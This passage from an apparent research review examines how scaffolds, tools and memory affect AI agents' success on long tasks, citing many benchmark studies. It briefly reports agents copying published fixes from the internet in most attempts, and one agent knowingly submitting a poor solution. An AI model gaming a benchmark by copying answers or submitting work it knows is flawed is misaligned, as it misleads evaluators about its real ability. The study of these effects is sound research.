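The formula for long tasks assumes that every step is equally risky and that mistakes are independent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that these assumptions roughly fitted METR's early data. Each agent seemed to have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human.

Ord gave the idea up in February 2026, after a new analysis of the data used a curve in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord explains that the chance of success is now

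0.5^((t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. A constant failure rate means k = 1. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

When k is lower, the success rate falls less steeply as tasks get longer, so a given task passes from failure to success more gradually as the horizon grows. The task length that agents can complete with very high reliability is much harder to estimate. METR's curve fits about as well as this one, but according to Ord, the two curves' estimates of that length at 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20.

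A falling failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more reliable as they work. The curve compares different tasks, and a given agent can't complete some of them at any length, which would produce the same pattern. Within a single run, one error tends to lead to others. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

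Clumping can make a long run more likely to finish without errors. If each step depends only on the one before, the software figures imply that 4.8% of all steps are wrong. If those errors were independent, 0.7% of 100-step runs would be free of them, compared with 4.8% when the errors clump. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that independent errors are a useful starting assumption but not an established law, and that runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course.

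One reason errors clump is that the agent's own record contains its earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a number for each word in a list and had them keep a running total as the words arrived one by one. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first word, but even the best model tested without reasoning steps fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, later accuracy dropped further, even in very large models. Deleting the history reduced the effect. Models trained to reason before answering did not show it, so it may be mostly a problem of the past.

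Mistakes also need not be fatal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability q per step. A contaminated one recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. The average number of steps before failure is then

(r + b) / (bq) + 1/b

With the paper's illustrative values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, a run lasts 53 steps on average if the agent never recovers from errors. With a recovery rate r of 0.45, the average rises to 353 steps, although the first error comes just as early. A log of failed repairs could raise r by showing the agent what to undo. The average length grows linearly with r, so only a large improvement in recovery would produce a large gain.

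### Tasks that outgrow the window

External storage makes a more abrupt difference when the information a task requires doesn't fit into the window. Suppose an agent keeps accounts for a company's customers, any of whom may make the next payment, and each account takes 30 tokens. With 6,000 customers the accounts take 180,000 tokens, which fit into a window of 200,000. With 8,000 customers they take 240,000, so more than 1,300 accounts must be left out, and the agent will process the next payment from any of those customers incorrectly. If the accounts are in a file, the agent can fetch one at a time, and the number of customers hardly matters.

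Li and Wang (2025) make this limit exact in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. For a model of fixed size that can write any number of steps, the window has to grow in proportion to the memory the problem requires rather than the time it takes. Solving a Sokoban puzzle, in which the player pushes crates around a warehouse, can take an enormous number of moves, but a solver can work from the current position without a record of every earlier one. The length of a job is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs an external store. Repairing the March report might take days and still depend on only a page of facts, which a good summary could hold.

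External storage removes the limit on how much information an agent can keep, which a larger window only raises. Removing the limit can happen only once, like Vinding's changes from zero to one, and agents have had external storage since at least AutoGPT. Later gains have to come from finding the right note more efficiently or using it with fewer mistakes, and agents can improve gradually at both.

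## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Theory can identify limits on what a model can do with a given kind of storage, but only experiments can show how much current models gain from a better scaffold. Researchers usually run one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks, so any consistent difference in scores comes from the scaffold.

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain of various improvements made after training. This is the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues noted in a 2026 analysis that the estimates for some of these techniques ranged from 10 to 100 times. The estimate for LATS, a scaffold that searches through alternative courses of action, was about ten times. If developers quadrupled training compute every year, a tenfold gain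 would equal about 20 months of compute growth. Models and scaffolds have both changed considerably since 2023, and newer experiments have produced conflicting results about how much scaffolds matter.

### Studies that found large differences

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds and published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. GAIA's questions are written for general assistants and require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each.

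One scaffold was the plain ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner that breaks up the task, an actor that carries out the parts, and a rater that checks progress and can ask for changes. In the last, the model wrote a complete plan without using any tools, and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The gaps between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
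|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The gap was largest for Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, which answered 56% of the Level 2 questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. ReAct also made the most tool calls, averaging 22 per attempt on Level 2, compared with 8.8 and 6.4 for the other two scaffolds. But when a tool call failed, ReAct agents reached the right answer only 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% for the others.

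There are several reasons to discount the 28-point gap. It excludes attempts that hit a software fault on Anthropic's side. Counting those attempts as wrong answers, which penalises the two structured scaffolds, cuts the gap to 14 points. The fault occurred when agents fetched web pages, so excluding the affected attempts may also have removed some of the harder questions. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Those two helped Opus by nearly the same amount in Starace's statistical model, so the tools may account for a good part of the gap. Finally, the gap is the highest of three scores minus the lowest, so random variation would produce a gap of a few points even if the three scaffolds were identical.

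The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs models in more than one scaffold, has recorded even larger gaps. One of its benchmarks is a small version of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software and the software's own tests check the fixes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for this kind of work, and 34% in the leaderboard's own general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively. For o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, the gap was nearly 48 points.

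Gundlach and colleagues analyzed the leaderboard's cost and accuracy results for 18 models on a range of benchmarks. In some cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to one made for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The price of running AI at a fixed level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so they equate the largest of these savings with roughly two years of progress. They also found that, after allowing for price and benchmark, the scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the model did.

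Making an agent a hundred times cheaper to run lets it do new tasks only if its user spends the savings on longer runs or more attempts, and these succeed where one short run failed.

*How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy. It analyses scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and finds that choosing the best scaffold gains about as much as choosing the best model. It also finds that some scaffolds suit some models better than others. Teams that submit scores to a leaderboard choose which model to pair with which scaffold, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that looked at the same leaderboard, also found large gaps between scaffolds, but concluded that agents still need a model that is good at planning, coding and debugging.

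### Studies that found small differences

If scaffold engineering made a large difference at the frontier, the difference should show up in Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have worked hard to improve. METR checked this in February 2026 because readers doubted time horizons it had measured with two much plainer scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Triframe adds an adviser, several parallel proposals for each action, and raters that choose among them.

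METR estimated how reliable each comparison was by resampling the tasks at random many times. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from eight million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

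This result doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equally good. Time horizons are uncertain enough to hide a moderate difference, and METR thought that small changes to its versions of both products might help. It also used the ordinary GPT-5 in Codex rather than the variant trained for it, though it doubted that the variant would more than double the horizon. Even a doubling would be worth only about three months of progress. The tests ran without a human user, too, while both products are mostly used interactively. (GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who wasn't there.)

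Results on office work are similar. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) asked agents to produce the spreadsheets, slides and reports that junior investment bankers make. A task takes a banker five hours on average, and the score is the weighted share of items on a long checklist that the finished files satisfy.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Minutes per task with GPT-5.2 |
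|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 53.0 | 54.5 | 30 |
| OpenCode | 53.2 | 56.1 | 16 |
| Goose | 52.9 | 56.7 | 17 |

Each model's scores differ by about two points at most across scaffolds, and no scaffold is best for both models. Running times differ much more. Lau and colleagues raised scores noticeably without changing the model by adding an experienced banker's knowledge and formatting conventions to the request. The information the model has about the job seems to matter more here than how the loop is arranged.

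An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail it in the next, and neither of these studies reveals much about this chance variation. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared changing the scaffold with running the same one again. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a second run in the same scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

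No scaffold did best with all seven models. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 37 of the 45 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, 38 in OpenCode, and 36 or 37 in Claude Code, depending on the run. Forty-five tasks are too few to detect small differences, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on the benchmark's easier tasks. On those tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about one point. Costs differed between scaffolds by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another.

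Scaffolds had the smallest effect in scientific work. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds more than 25,000 times, on problems ranging from molecular simulation to identifying unknown chemicals. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

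They then copied steps from an earlier successful run into the agent's context window. In routine computational work, one or two steps were enough to raise success above the baseline. In problems that required forming and testing hypotheses, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. This is evidence against an overhang, at least for these models on these problems, because a few correct steps should have been enough if the models already had the ability and only needed a better start.

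### How both results can be true

How much of the variation in scores comes from scaffolds depends on which models and scaffolds a study includes. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which they picked because they had similar scores on a coding leaderboard. Their three scaffolds ranged from a deliberately bare loop to one with retries, checks on every step and the ability to return to an earlier state. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the fullest scaffold added 8.5 to 13 points, and scores varied about eight times as much between scaffolds as between models. That ratio is high partly because the models were chosen to be similar, which keeps the variation between them small.

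Ríos-García and colleagues did nearly the opposite, testing models that included GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025 with two fairly simple loops as scaffolds. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers many benchmarks and four well-known scaffolds, and finds that the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. None of these ratios holds for agents in general. The gain in points is more useful, provided the baseline is known.

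A poor baseline can produce a very large gain. The leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold makes the model take every action by writing Python code, and some models may be bad at this. Gundlach and colleagues point out that all their results depend on this baseline. Liu and Han cite a clearer case, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to a benchmark with minimal adapter code and 73.4% with the full adapter. Most of that difference is unrelated to the scaffold's quality. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with plain scaffolds that already worked well, which left much less room for improvement.

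Some scaffolds hinder a model. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because that model often writes very long replies. When a reply reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of starting again. Removing such obstacles can raise a score a great deal, but only to the level the model could already reach in other scaffolds.

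The models' own reasoning may explain part of the disagreement. Many recent models can write out a long train of thought before they act, but Starace turned this off to save money. A scaffold that makes the model plan first may therefore have supplied planning that the model would otherwise have done itself. When Liu and Han turned reasoning off for one small model, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose two or three in Claude Code and OpenCode. This is only a hint, because a difference of that size on 45 tasks could be luck, but Starace's gaps might well be smaller with reasoning on.

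Limits on time and tokens matter too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a 20-point gap between two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.4, and a 30-point gap with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. When they allowed more time, the first gap closed and the second shrank to five points. The slower scaffold had been running out of time on tasks it could otherwise finish. Its slowness is a disadvantage for a user in a hurry, but the original gaps don't mean the faster scaffold had brought out hidden ability in the model.

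Developers can also tune a scaffold to a benchmark. Most of the specialised scaffolds in Gundlach and colleagues' data ran on only one benchmark each, so nobody knows how well they would do on other work. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes several teams as directly optimising for Terminal-Bench 2.0. On that benchmark, an automatically designed scaffold scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, and a good hand-built one scored 74.7%. The difference is about one and a half tasks out of 89. Gains of this size are more typical when the baseline is already strong.

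A scaffold that helps one model may do nothing for another. OpenCode trailed with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, in two separate runs. Training may be one reason for such differences. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one scaffold lost up to 29 points when used with another. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may train its models inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit them. Some of the benefit of a good pairing would then come from the model's weights, and adding new software to an old model would not reproduce it.

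### Whether better models gain less

A scaffold's value should shrink as models improve if it mainly makes up for their weaknesses, but it should grow if models and scaffolds are complements, as Ngo thought computing power and new ideas might be.

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of varying strength. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bug fixes, OpenCode's advantage fell from about six points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek, the advantage was small for the weakest and strongest models and larger for those in the middle. OpenCode's extra features helped less when a model was too weak to use them or strong enough to fix many of the bugs without them.

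Public scores on SWE-bench Verified also show a scaffold's advantage shrinking with a newer model. The scaffold OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. The drop is partly because the newer model left fewer failures to fix, but OpenHands also fixed a smaller share of them. It had 29% fewer failures than mini-SWE-agent with the older model and 16% fewer with the newer one.

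The pattern reversed on open-ended work. In ProgramBench, agents must recreate a whole program from scratch, partly by running the original and watching how it behaves. OpenCode did not consistently help the older models on this benchmark, but it did help the newest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 52.5% in OpenCode on ProgramBench, while its scores on the bug fixes were 33.7% and 34.3%. Long, loosely defined jobs leave more decisions to the agent, such as how long to explore before starting to build.

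Hu and colleagues examined how agents used that freedom. In one task, the agent with the plain scaffold ran the original program 133 times but still missed its main functions, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With the researchers' own, fuller scaffold, the agent ran the program 43 times and its copy passed 68%. In another task, the agent with the plain scaffold ran the original only three times before it started writing, and its copy passed 62% of the tests. With the fuller scaffold, it ran the original 45 times and its copy passed 75%.

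They also added the parts of this fuller scaffold one at a time. Sub-agents with jobs specific to the benchmark, such as comparing the copy's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 points for the best Qwen model and 4.5 for the best DeepSeek model. General-purpose sub-agents lowered both models' scores. Compressing the older contents of the context window lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because the agents lost details they needed later. All the parts together added 7.4 and 6.2 points, which brought the scaffold to within about two points of Claude Code, so a few components account for most of what a full product adds.

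At the other end of the scale, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. They had four models, with between 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters (another word for weights), and 18 tasks that required the agent to leave files behind. One of the five scaffolds, Mingbird, was their own. The average scores, out of 100, were:

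| Parameters | Mingbird | pi | Goose | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 66 | 17 | 19 | 11 | 1 |
| 1.9 billion | 59 | 41 | 37 | 30 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 76 | 71 | 26 | 0 | 28 |
| 4.7 billion | 97 | 89 | 72 | 63 | 15 |

These are some of the largest differences that anyone has measured with a fixed model. They come mostly from agents that got stuck and produced nothing. In one run with the smallest model, the pi scaffold had no tool for listing a directory, so the model tried to do it from the command line and mistyped the path. It repeated the same failing command 273 times, until its context window was full. In Mingbird, which has such a tool and blocks repeated calls, the same model finished most of the task. Turning off one of the rules against repetition lowered the smallest model's average by 41 points, though a rerun with nothing changed could move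 a single task's score by nearly as much. (Two reruns of the smallest model in Mingbird gave averages of 50 and 43 instead of 66.)

The table gives mixed evidence on whether scaffolds matter less for larger models. As model size increases, Mingbird's lead over its best rival falls from 48 points to about 7. The difference between the best and worst scaffolds rises from 65 points to 82, but only because mini-SWE-agent requires replies in a format that most of these models can't produce at any size. Mingbird also scores close to the maximum with the largest models, so its lead could hardly have stayed large. The model with 3.7 billion parameters comes from a different family, which may explain the odd results in that row. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't settle the question with their data.

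Starace's results don't settle the question either. At Level 1, the gap between scaffolds shrank steadily from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, as in Hu and colleagues' bug fixes. At Level 2 it stayed large for all three, which would make sense if harder questions leave more for a scaffold to do. But GPT-5.5, another leading model, gained little at either level, so ability alone can't explain why Opus gained so much. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a related benchmark, tests how well models can improve other agents' scaffolds. On GAIA, the stronger models at first seemed more sensitive to the scaffold they themselves worked in, but that pattern disappeared once the comparison included the scaffold each model's developer had made for it.

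How much a scaffold helps seems to depend more on the kind of task than on the strength of the model. Once models can do a task reliably, better scaffolds add little, and the remaining gains come from longer and less clearly defined work. A particular scaffold may therefore become less useful as models improve, while scaffolds in general continue to matter because people give better models harder jobs.

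### Adding and removing tools

Tools are part of the scaffold, but unlike a planning step or a set of raters, they can make a previously impossible action possible. An agent with no tools cannot open the files of the program it is supposed to repair, so it would score zero. Adding the first tool that opens those files can make the score jump from zero, but every coding scaffold described above already includes such a tool.

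Adding more tools has a smaller effect. Hu and colleagues gave mini-SWE-agent four extra tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files, which it could already do from the command line. On ProgramBench, the best Qwen model's score rose from 42.9% to 47.5%, and the best DeepSeek model's from 45.1% to 48.7%. The tools helped the agents get these actions right more easily, and they made only 12% to 16% more tool calls.

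A very strong model may not need that help. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, the command line. With other ways to edit files still available, Claude Opus 5 solved as many of the 45 hard tasks as before in each test, give or take one. Liu and Han also cite a study that found capable models do as well with a command line alone, and at lower cost.

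Removing tools can even improve an agent's performance. Zhang and colleagues list a case from the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to two and saw its success rate rise from 80% to 100%. The rise could be as little as one more success in five attempts, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. But it is plausible that having fewer tools helps, because the model has to read the description of every tool at every step, and each extra tool is another chance to choose badly. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

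Internet access can raise scores by letting agents copy published answers. In Liu and Han's early runs with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the repair that the software's developers had posted online in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Otherwise, a comparison of agents with and without web access would have shown a large gain from the tool, most of it from copying.

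### A two-year gap and the conditions for a jump

The largest gap in these experiments, measured in time, is the hundredfold difference in cost that Gundlach and colleagues equate with two years of progress. It does not meet the first condition for a jump, because the best available system did not improve. The comparison starts from a general-purpose scaffold, and the cheaper alternatives were already on the same leaderboard. Switching to one would have saved a user a great deal of money without changing the lowest known cost of reaching that accuracy. The 34-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails the same condition. SWE-agent dates from 2024 and the model from September 2025, so the better combination was available from the day the model came out.

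Speed is the easiest condition to meet, because changing a scaffold takes about as long as installing a program. A company that replaces an unsuitable scaffold could see a sudden improvement in its own work even if the best available agents have not improved.

It is harder to tell whether any of these gains departed from the earlier trend. Gundlach and colleagues say that their data covers too little time to show how scaffolds have improved. In a small test, Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in the current release of Claude Code and in one from a year earlier, and the number of hard tasks it solved differed by at most one. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. With the model held fixed, scores did not improve significantly across those releases, while the number of tokens used nearly doubled.

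## Experiments that give agents memory or take it away

Comparing two scaffolds rarely shows what memory contributes by itself, because they usually also differ in their prompts, tools and control loops. Ablation experiments come closer by running an agent on the same tasks with its memory and then with all or part of that memory removed. The results depend largely on whether an agent without memory can get the same information some other way. They are less consistent than the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) implies when it concludes from such experiments that having memory often matters more than the choice of model.

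### What each kind of memory does at a given step

Du describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In the managing step, a good scaffold merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes outdated information.

Suppose a shop's support agent agrees on Monday to refund a customer $40 for a damaged lamp once the customer mails it back. On Wednesday they agree on $55 instead. On Friday, in a new session, the customer writes that the lamp is on its way and asks for the refund.

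| Design | What the scaffold keeps | What the model sees on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Appended notes | Every note or transcript, in order | Both amounts, with $55 after $40 |
| Searchable records | Separate records | The records most similar to the request, perhaps with both amounts |
| Summary | A short text that a model rewrites after each session | $55, if the last rewrite kept it |
| Fact store | Named entries such as "agreed refund" | $55, which replaced $40 |
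| Stored skills | Programs or instructions for a type of job | How to issue a refund, but not the amount |
| Memory agent | Notes that a second model maintains | A reminder that the amount is now $55, or nothing |

Appended notes are the simplest design, but the model has to reread all of them at every step. A scaffold that searches records usually converts each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then copies the few records closest to the request into the prompt. An index like the one in Mainen's Library Theorem reduces the work of searching, but it doesn't show which of two similar records is current.

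Summaries stay short but lose rare details. Du gives the example of a user who says on the first day never to call the production database directly. That warning may be in the first summary but gone by the third.

### Tasks that are impossible without memory

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) built tasks much like the lamp refund, in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. A user states a fact in one session, and the agent has to act on it in a later one. A program checked that the fact appeared nowhere in the later session's inputs and that no tool could reveal it. Without memory, GPT-4.1 mini never succeeded. On the easiest tasks, which depend on a single fact that never changes, five kinds of memory raised its success rate to between 55% and 100%.

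Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, both much stronger models, also scored zero without memory in a smaller test, because a model cannot work out a number it has no access to. The design of the tasks guarantees this threshold effect, and any agent with a working notes file is already past the threshold.

An agent that sees only recent messages may not need a separate memory store. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) had four models from the GPT-5 family plan a trip while seeing only the last four messages. The user stated five requirements early on and later asked the model to list them. Without memory, no run recalled any of them, even when the instructions warned the model that old messages would disappear. With a searchable store, the models averaged between 3.6 and 4.8. But when the instructions told them to repeat every requirement at the end of each reply, they recalled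 all five in all 20 runs.

Repetition costs more as a conversation grows. Over 25 turns, it cost 23% to 58% more than running without memory, while an improved version of the store cost at most 26% more.

### Tasks that only seem to need memory

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *MemGym* that it is hard to write a task that requires memory. The research questions they gave agents were supposed to depend on facts from several documents the agent had read earlier. In a trial, however, models scored 70% to 85% without any memory, because they already knew the answers from training. After the researchers replaced the real names and numbers with invented ones and fixed other faults, the average score without memory fell to 11%, compared with 81% for a model that had all the relevant notes.

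Similarly, 44% of the 7,690 candidate questions about code failed the researchers' checks because a model could answer them from their wording or from an unrelated project's records.

Xu and colleagues also added memory to agents on existing benchmarks. Once an agent's history passed a set length, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. On about a thousand bug-fixing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8% with or without the summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 44% to 43%, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 22.3% to 19.1%. A coding agent can reopen the files it has edited, which hold most of its progress and so already serve as external memory. We can therefore learn little from these tests about how an agent would do with no storage.

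Summaries seemed more useful in customer service, where promises and requests exist only in the conversation. On the 288 tasks of τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses a company's tools to help a simulated customer, summaries raised Haiku's score from 50% to 58.7%. However, a second set of runs without memory, with the same model and tasks, scored 57.6%. The apparent gain of 8.7 points is therefore only slightly larger than the 7.6-point difference between two baselines that should have been equal. Summaries with fixed headings scored only 2.5 points above the second baseline.

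Another benchmark, MemoryArena (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes each stage of a task depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent may have to buy a television in one session and a stand that fits it in the next. *MemoryArena* reports low completion rates for agents whether they used long context windows, retrieval or external memory, even though such agents had nearly perfect scores on older tests of recall. Du reports that replacing active memory with a long context window cut task completion on this benchmark from over 80% to roughly 45%, but these figures don't match the paper's results and are too doubtful to count as a measure of what memory adds.

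Memory also can't make up for a model that is bad at the task. *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, on MemoryArena's travel tasks with many kinds of memory. The model scored between 2.6% and 4.0% with every kind, even with credit for partly satisfied requirements.

### Stored skills and ten games of cards

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, made stored skills popular. After it wrote a program for a task such as crafting a tool and checked that it worked, it saved the program with a short description. It could later find the program by that description and use it as a step in a harder task. Du's survey says in one place that Voyager reached the game's technology milestones 15.3 times more slowly without its skill library, but elsewhere it gives 15.3 as Voyager's speed advantage over earlier Minecraft agents. Those agents also differed from Voyager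 in other ways, so the number doesn't reliably measure what the library contributed.

*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested skills in the form of written advice. The agent played Slay the Spire 2, a card game that requires hundreds of decisions and that human players win only 16% of the time at the easiest level. When the agent reached a situation such as a boss fight, the scaffold added advice for that type of situation to the context window. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent won three of ten games without stored skills and six of ten with them.

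Ten games per condition provide little evidence. If the agent had a 45% chance of winning each game with or without skills, two sets of ten games would still differ by three or more wins about 26% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for the win rate are 11% to 60% without skills and 31% to 83% with them. The experiment would have needed about 42 games in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

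The comparison also changed more than the skills. The agent that won three games had a more restricted prompt, and with the full prompt but no skills it won four. That leaves two extra wins for the skills. Adding summaries of past games to the skills made no difference, since the agent again won six. (Cheng and colleagues describe the result as directional and not statistically significant.)

### A second model that reminds the first

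A note helps only if the model uses it at the right moment. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a separate memory agent that decides when to remind the working agent of something. At every step, the memory agent reads the task and the last eight messages and updates its notes on the facts of the task and what the working agent has tried. It then either sends a short reminder or stays silent. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the company's records showed a regular member. The working agent paid compensation based on the claim when it ran without reminders. When the memory agent was added, it sent a reminder to rely on the records.

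| Working model and benchmark | Alone | With the memory agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, τ²-Bench | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, τ²-Bench | 66.2% | 68.7% |

On Terminal-Bench, the memory agent, running on Opus 4.6, seems to lift Sonnet 4.5 past Opus 4.6, a newer and stronger model. This gain was therefore not possible before Opus 4.6 came out. When the agent receiving the reminders also ran on Opus 4.6, the gain was two tasks out of 85. The memory agent also did not raise the best score on the benchmark, because other scaffolds had scored around 75% with Opus 4.6.

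The notes may account for little of the gain. In a further test on τ²-Bench, Sonnet scored 61.2% with the full memory agent and 60.8% when the second model wrote reminders without keeping notes. Most of the average benefit could therefore come from a stronger model watching every step. The notes did seem to make the help more consistent across tasks. Without them, reminders raised Sonnet's score on telecom tasks by 11 points but lowered it on airline tasks by 6.

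*HyMem* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) was designed to keep unimportant text out of the main context window from the start. A planner hands each search to an executor, which works in its own window and returns a short report, after which the scaffold discards the executor's window. The planner relies on these reports and on three summaries, which cover finished milestones, the current goal, and lessons about using the tools. With DeepSeek-V4, this scaffold scored 66.7% on GAIA, compared with 56.6% for ReAct. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents, it scored 61.3%, compared with 56.6%. Almost all of the gain on BrowseComp-Plus came from the hardest third of the questions, where the score rose from 14% to 30%.

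Removing HyMem's memory module lowered its score on BrowseComp-Plus from 63% to 54%, and on GAIA, with the weaker model Qwen3-32B, from 32% to 13.4%. These drops probably overstate what memory would add to an ordinary agent. HyMem discards most of what it reads, so without its summaries it retains less than a plain ReAct loop, which keeps its history. On BrowseComp-Plus, the version without memory scored slightly lower than ReAct.

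### Old facts and unread notes

In the lamp example, a search may return both $40 and $55. Mishra and Mishra tested this by having the user change a fact before the agent needed it. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent acted on the latest value, averaged over the three kinds of work.

| Memory | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
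| Search by embedding | 48 | 58 | 72 |
| Summary | 93 | 97 | 100 |
| Fact store | 91 | 97 | 90 |

Search did worst because it returned old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. Summaries and fact stores replaced the old value when the new one arrived. Full transcripts show the order of events, but they cost 2.7 times as much per session as having no memory, even in these short tasks. Search was also erratic, scoring 45%, 90% and 75% in three repetitions with GPT-4.1 mini in customer support.

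The agent often failed to use the latest value even when search returned it. In the first round of these tests, search returned the latest value in 55 sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30. In the others, it sometimes chose the old value, took an average or asked the user. The true share of ignored values may be a little lower, because a human check found that the automatic scoring sometimes missed cases where the agent had used the value.

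A wrong note can be worse than a missing one, because an agent that lacks the refund amount may ask for it, while an agent with an old amount may pay it. Mishra and Mishra added out-of-date records to the customer-support memories. At the higher of two rates, 30%, success fell by 25 percentage points with a memory that combined search and a fact store. It fell by 20 points with the fact store alone, though that result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The combined memory had the larger drop because search brought back old values that the fact store had removed.

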